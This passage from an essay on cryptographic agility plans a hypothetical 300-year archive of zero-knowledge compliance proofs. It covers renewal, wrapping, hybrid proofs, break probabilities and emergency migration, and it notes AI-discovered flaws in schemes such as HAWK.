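A hybrid gives operators time to replace a failed component, but only if the system allows it. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) describes *cryptographic agility* as the ability to swap algorithms quickly when someone finds a new attack. The NSA wants operators to build in this ability, and warns that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Agility also addresses part of Schneier's concern about new schemes.

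American caller ID shows how hard it can be to replace a signature algorithm. The carrier that starts a call signs a token to vouch for the number, and the carrier that delivers the call checks it. The carriers' certificates could hold only P-256 keys until a revision in September 2025 allowed P-384 keys too. But the standard still requires only one type of token signature, which uses P-256, so the new certificates will be of little use until every carrier's software can handle a second type.

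Agility is risky because an attacker will pick the weakest algorithm that a system still accepts. Each replacement therefore needs a date after which the system refuses new signatures of the old kind. Chrome's deadline sets such a date for certificate authorities. Ethereum can set one with a hard fork at a chosen slot. From that slot on, upgraded software accepts only the new kind of signature for new blocks, and it applies the old rules only to earlier blocks.

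## A worked plan for a compliance archive kept for 300 years

A cut-off date stops a system from accepting new forgeries, but somebody still has to keep the older records believable. The archive below is hypothetical, and its break rates are invented. It opens in 2030 and receives 10,000 compliance proofs a year from companies that fine-tune AI models. In 2330, readers should still be able to tell which of those companies followed the rules of their time.

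### What has to survive besides the proof

A stored proof is useless without the files needed to interpret and check it. *Native proof verification*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, describes how an Ethereum program checks an SP1 proof using the proof itself, the public values and a 32-byte identifier for the program that originally ran. The identifier lets the checker reject a proof about a different program, but it doesn't reveal what the original program tested. *sp1-verifier 6.4.0*, the docs.rs manual for SP1's checking software, adds that the verification keys should update with every release. A valid proof from 2030 may therefore fail when checked with a key from 2035.

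For each proof, the archive stores a bundle with these parts:

- the rule as the regulator wrote it, and the source code of the program that tests it
- the compiler that turned the source code into equations
- the public statement, including the company's commitments to its data and model
- the proof, with the matching versions of the verification key and the checking program
- the setup transcript, if the proof is pairing-based
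- the security settings, such as the hash function and the number of queries

The evidence of date sits beside the bundle and grows with each renewal.

The rule appears as both legal text and code because the two can disagree. A later court may find that the code allowed something the law forbade, just as Google's circuit checker accepted an invalid circuit. Both versions need a date, or somebody could later swap in less strict code and claim that the company had followed it.

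By 2330, no machine may be able to run the checking program. The archive therefore includes a written specification and a set of test files, some valid and some deliberately damaged, with the correct result for each. Anyone who writes a new checker from the specification can test it on those files first.

None of this takes much space. A 250-kilobyte hash-based proof and a 100-kilobyte lattice-based one add up to 350 kilobytes per record, or about one terabyte for the three million records produced over 300 years. Most of the programs and keys are each used for thousands of proofs, so they add little per record.

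### Four ways to carry a proof forward

| Method | Main cost | What it can reveal | Latest moment | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp and renew | Rehashing up to 1 terabyte at each renewal | Nothing beyond the public bundle | Before the proof system breaks, then before each time-stamp breaks | A proof that was false when it got its date |
| Keep the witness and prove again | Storing every record, and days of computing per proof | The whole record, if the store leaks | Before the commitment stops being binding | A lost record |
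| Wrap the old proof in a new one | About 9.4 million processor steps to check each Groth16 proof | Nothing more, if the new proof is zero-knowledge | Before the old system breaks, with evidence of the date | An old proof that was false |
| Issue hybrid proofs | Two proving runs and about 350 kilobytes | Whatever the leakier proof reveals | When the company issues the proof | A mistake that both proofs share |

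Renewal, the method that outlasted MD5 and SHA-1, takes the least work. At 500 megabytes per second, one computer can reread the whole archive in about 35 minutes. *MoPS* (2017), a modular scheme for long-term storage, lets an archive choose who issues its time-stamps separately from its data structure, because different issuers require different kinds of trust. This archive uses that option to keep two chains, one that time-stamping authorities sign and one that it prints in newspapers. Neither chain can make a proof valid if it was already a forgery in 2030.

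A company that still has the witness can prove its statement again after the old proof system has broken, as long as the old commitment is still binding. For example, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Zcash's developers acknowledge in their specification that a quantum-safe proof system would not be enough for the Sapling and Orchard pools. The commitments to coins in those pools are not binding against a quantum computer, so a forger with one could spend coins that never existed.

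Proving again also takes time. The fine-tuning system mentioned at the start needs 17 to 31 seconds for each training step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

Privacy is a bigger problem. Companies use zero-knowledge proofs so that nobody else has to hold their data, and an archive of witnesses would put all of that data in one place. If the archive had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within 300 years would be about 26%. A later government could also order the archive's operators to hand over the data. Secret sharing, as in LINCOS, makes theft harder but gives little protection against a government with power over enough of the servers. In this plan, each company keeps its own witness for 20 years and then destroys it, which reduces the chance of a leak to about 2% at the same annual rate.

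### Why wrapping after the break preserves nothing

*Recursive wrapping* means making a new proof of the statement "I know a proof that the old checking program accepts." Google's certificate put a hash-based proof inside a Groth16 proof, whereas an archive would put old Groth16 proofs inside hash-based ones. Roy's *Succinct Ships* reports that checking a Groth16 proof inside SP1 takes about 9.4 million processor steps with special circuits for the curve arithmetic, and 174 million without them.

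*Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) gives the general theory of nesting one proof inside another. The outer proof shows that its maker knew an accepted inner proof. This is good evidence for the original statement only while nobody can find accepted proofs of false statements. Once the inner system breaks, a forger can find such a proof and wrap it.

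In the toy setup from the Zcash example, the company that learned τ could open its commitment, [95], to 0 restricted examples, although the true number was 10. Suppose it now makes a STARK of the statement "I know a value that opens [95] to 0." The company does know such a value, because it forged one, so the statement is true and the STARK is valid. But the STARK doesn't prove that the company had 0 restricted examples, even if the STARK's hash function is perfectly secure.

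Wrapping the proof before the break does not help either if the wrapper has no time-stamp, because a forger can make a wrapper after the break and backdate it. The wrapper needs a time-stamp from before the break, and a time-stamp on the original proof would have worked just as well.

A wrapper added after the old proof system has broken can still work if it proves "I know an accepted old proof, and it belongs to the hash tree whose root appeared in a newspaper in 2030." The hash function must still prevent forgers from fitting a new proof into the old tree. The evidence comes from the newspaper, and the wrapper adds convenience, because a reader needs only the new checking program and one short file can cover many old proofs. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration*, built a tool that merges proofs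 this way. It combines four hash-based proofs of about 190 kilobytes each into one proof of about that size. The individual proofs take a laptop a median of 111 seconds to make.

The archive keeps every original proof and wraps that original again at each ten-year renewal, so it never adds more than one layer. Wrapping each wrapper in the next would build up 30 layers over 300 years. Bitansky and colleagues' security argument recovers the witness one layer at a time, and each layer can make the extraction procedure polynomially slower. If each layer squared the running time, extracting from a forger who takes 2⁴⁰ steps would need 2⁸⁰ steps after one layer and 2¹⁶⁰ after two, and the theorem would then give no useful guarantee for a system with 128 bits of security. *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (2023) found that existing constructions lacked useful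 concrete bounds and studied how to provide them.

### Two proofs from the start

With a hybrid, the company proves the same statement under two families on the day of issue, and the reader requires both proofs. *HFIPay* (2026), a design for private payments, implements one relation in two interchangeable systems, Groth16 and a STARK of about 84 kilobytes. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) puts the size of a Groth16 proof at 256 bytes, so adding one would take almost no storage. But the curve Groth16 relies on may already be weak, so the archive pairs its STARK with a lattice-based proof instead.

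The STARK in *HFIPay*'s prototype does not yet mask the trace, so it is not zero-knowledge. A company that published it beside the Groth16 proof could reveal what the Groth16 proof hides. A hybrid of two ordinary proofs is sound if either proof is sound, but it keeps the record secret only if both proofs do.

In Applebaum and Kachlon (2025), in *How to Share an NP Statement*, this trade-off becomes adjustable. Given n proof systems, of which *s* are sound and *z* are zero-knowledge, their method produces a secure combination whenever

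s + z > n.

With two proof systems, the ordinary hybrid needs at least one to be sound and both to be zero-knowledge. A designer can instead choose a combination that needs both to be sound but only one to be zero-knowledge. With three systems, it is enough for two to be sound and two to be zero-knowledge, so one system can lose both properties without harm.

The company splits its witness into two random parts so that only one of its two proofs has to be zero-knowledge. It then simulates a protocol in which two parties, each holding one part, check the rule without revealing their parts to each other. Each proof covers one party's side. One side reveals nothing, because anyone could make it up without the witness, but two matching sides can exist only if some witness satisfies the rule. A commitment ties the sides together, and the construction fails if that commitment stops being binding.

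The proofs in an ordinary hybrid also share parts. If both refer to a single SHA-256 fingerprint of the training data, a collision in SHA-256 undermines both. The archive therefore requires two fingerprints made with unrelated hash functions, and each proof must show that a single record matches both. The archive also requires separate checking programs written by different people, because a problem with the checker made Google's proof fail.

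### The chance of failure over 300 years

Suppose that each family breaks once in 50 years on average and that one break in ten comes without warning. Staff replace a family in time whenever they get a warning, so only breaks without warning count. These happen at a rate of 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500 a year, or 0.6 times in 300 years on average. If breaks are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. An archive that relies on one family at a time has about a 45% chance of at least one break without warning.

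Now suppose that the archive always relies on two families, and that every ten years its staff find and replace any family that has broken. A forger needs both to break without warning within the same ten years. For one family, the chance in a given decade is

1 − e^(−10/500) ≈ 0.0198.

For two unrelated families it is 0.0198², or about 0.00039. Over 30 decades, the chance that this happens at least once is

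1 − (1 − 0.00039)³⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

But the families may be related. If one unwarned break in ten affects both at once, double breaks happen at a rate of 1/5,000 a year, and the chance of at least one in 300 years is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%. The breaks that happen separately bring the total to almost 7%.

Renewing every year would reduce the 1.2% to 0.12%, and adding a third unrelated family would reduce it to about 0.02%. Neither change would lower the 6% if the shared cause also broke the third family. A third family is therefore worth paying for only if it would probably survive whatever broke the other two.

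Warned breaks are much more common, at about 5.4 per family. The staff should expect around 11 planned replacements over the life of the archive. The table shows how the results depend on the invented rates.

| Changed assumption | One family | Two unrelated families | Shared cause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Staff discover breaks only every 30 years | 45% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
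| Breaks are five times as frequent for the first 20 years | 53% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Half of all breaks come without warning | 95% | 24% | 26% |

The share of breaks that come without warning matters most. If breaks are more frequent early on, the first 20 years account for more of the two-family risk than the remaining 280.

### How AI affects these assumptions

Researchers may find many flaws early, while AI models work through schemes that few people have studied, and fewer once the weak schemes are gone. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model took about 60 hours to find the weakness in the signature scheme HAWK, and that each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000. At that price, $10 million would pay for a hundred such projects. Constructions will probably fail more often than the mathematical problems they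 rely on. In all eight failures that Olejnik and Naskrecki found with AI agents, the mistake was one level above the supporting assumption.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson expects AI to have much less effect on symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions. The second discovery was an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of the standard cipher AES, and he thinks it may matter more that the model found nothing stronger. If he is right, the plan should assume a lower break rate for hash functions than for lattices or curves, and one member of every hybrid should be hash-based.

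The sources also disagree about how badly HAWK failed, so the archive needs a written definition of a break. Constantin reports that the attack cut the scheme's key strength in half. Aumasson puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from 128, which is still impractical to attack. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the work needed to break the smallest test version fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, which is within reach of a single server.

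The independence assumption looks weaker still. One model attacked both HAWK and AES, although their mathematics has little in common. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to new algorithms for elliptic curves and, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group notes, for structured lattices. A discoverer with a tool that works on two families can therefore break both, and one who keeps the first result secret will probably keep the second secret too. In October, about six weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their discoveries, Birch passed on a report that AI companies were discreetly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols. The assumed rate of one shared break in every ten unwarned breaks may well be too low.

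### Routine renewal and emergency migration

At least every ten years, the archive's staff carry out this routine:

1. They reread every bundle and extend both date chains, using a different hash function for each.
2. They print the new roots and send copies to libraries in several countries.
3. They have an outside team write a new checker from the specification and run it on the test files.
4. They recalculate the security of every stored proof from the theorems and attacks known by then.
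5. They rehearse replacing one proof family with another.

In an emergency, the response depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Rehashing takes almost no effort, so a credible rumour is enough to start it. Chrome's decision to drop P-256 without giving a reason would have been enough to start rehashing.

Replacing a proof system takes much longer. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* cites an estimate by Andreas Renz of three to five years for a planned replacement. Zcash opened its Ironwood pool two months after the discovery of the Orchard flaw, but it kept the proof system it already had. The archive therefore keeps a third family on standby, with finished and audited software. It switches if any of these events occurs:

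- The best published attack falls ten or more bits below the security claimed at issue, as happened with HAWK-512.
- Somebody breaks a reduced version that the archive had expected to hold.
- A standards body or the maker of a major program stops relying on the family.

From the date of the switch, the archive refuses new proofs that use the failed family.

Early action also saves time. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, migrating 4.45 million Ethereum accounts to new keys took 29.4 days if all the owners registered before the old signatures stopped working, and 235 days if they all had to recover their accounts afterwards.

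### Records from a suspect period

When a family fails, its *suspect period* runs from the earliest date somebody could plausibly have had the attack to the date the archive stopped accepting new proofs of that kind. The start date is a judgement, and new evidence may change it.

Jin and colleagues designed their migration for the same uncertainty, since the first quantum computer able to forge signatures may be kept secret. Users can register a new key with an old signature, but the registration can be corrected until a year after the network stops accepting those signatures. To correct it, the owner must prove knowledge of the wallet's seed, the secret from which the wallet derives its keys. A quantum computer cannot recover the seed from those keys. If nobody registers a new key for an account, it stays frozen until its owner provides the same proof.

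The archive adopts both the correction period and the freeze. Suppose that in 2075 the public learns of an attack on the lattice-based family, and investigators put its earliest plausible date at 2068. The staff then treat the records as follows:

- A proof that both date chains place before 2068 keeps its full standing.
- A proof from 2068 to 2075 now depends on its hash-based half alone. The staff mark it provisional and give the company a year to prove the statement again with the standby family.
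- If the hash-based half has failed too and the company no longer has the witness, the staff mark the proof unproven. They keep it without treating the company as guilty.

Seven years of records contain 70,000 proofs. If each covers a run of 10,000 steps, proving them all again at today's speeds would keep roughly 380 to 690 multi-processor machines busy for a year. The staff would have to begin with records that matter to open investigations. They also store the dates behind each classification so they can sort the records again if investigators move the start of the period to 2064.

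In Ethereum, a thief is an outsider who does not know the owner's seed, so knowledge of the seed can distinguish the owner from the thief. In the archive, the forger of a compliance proof may be the company itself, which has every secret an honest company would have, so no password or key can show whether the company is honest. The company has to produce a witness that matches a commitment that is still binding.

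### Inspections outside cryptography

The regulator inspects some records in full while the companies still have them, to catch forgeries and invented records that the proofs cannot expose. Each year it selects 300 of the 10,000 proofs using a newspaper hash that appears after the companies have published their commitments, so nobody can predict the selection.

If 1% of the records break the rule, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about

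1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If officials inspect 300 of the 10,000 records and only one breaks the rule, they have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore expose a widespread failure but will usually miss a single forgery. Where officials have an independent total, they can add a limit like Zcash's turnstile. Inspections also reduce privacy, because officials see the private data behind 300 proofs a year. The rule should state this so that companies know in advance.

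### If the routine lapses

Few institutions have maintained any technical routine for three centuries. The tradition of rebuilding the Ise shrine in Japan about every twenty years goes back to 690, but civil wars interrupted it for more than a century. The builders could resume afterwards, but an archive that stopped renewing its time-stamps for that long could no longer prove the dates they protected.

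Under the invented rates, a 50-year lapse would be more dangerous than any of the two-family cases in the table. With nobody acting on warnings, each family would have about a 63% chance of breaking during the lapse, and two unrelated families would have about a 40% chance of both breaking. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for the dates of existing records, because a forger would need a preimage attack on the old hash functions.

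The archive can also share the work of renewal among many custodians. If the proofs are zero-knowledge and the commitments hide their contents, the bundles reveal no private data, so anyone may hold a copy. A library, a university or a rival company can rehash its copy without asking permission, and a single custodian who renews on time preserves the dates for everyone. If ten custodians each had an independent 50% chance of lapsing in a given half-century, the chance of all ten lapsing would be about 0.1%. A world war could stop all of them at once, but the printed roots would remain in whichever libraries survived.

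Volunteers cannot take over tasks that need legal authority or private data, such as inspecting a sample or ordering a company to prove a statement again. The plan confines those tasks to the first 20 years after each proof, when the regulator that demanded the proof is most likely to still exist. If the regulator closed in 2100, its records would need only copying and rehashing from 2120.
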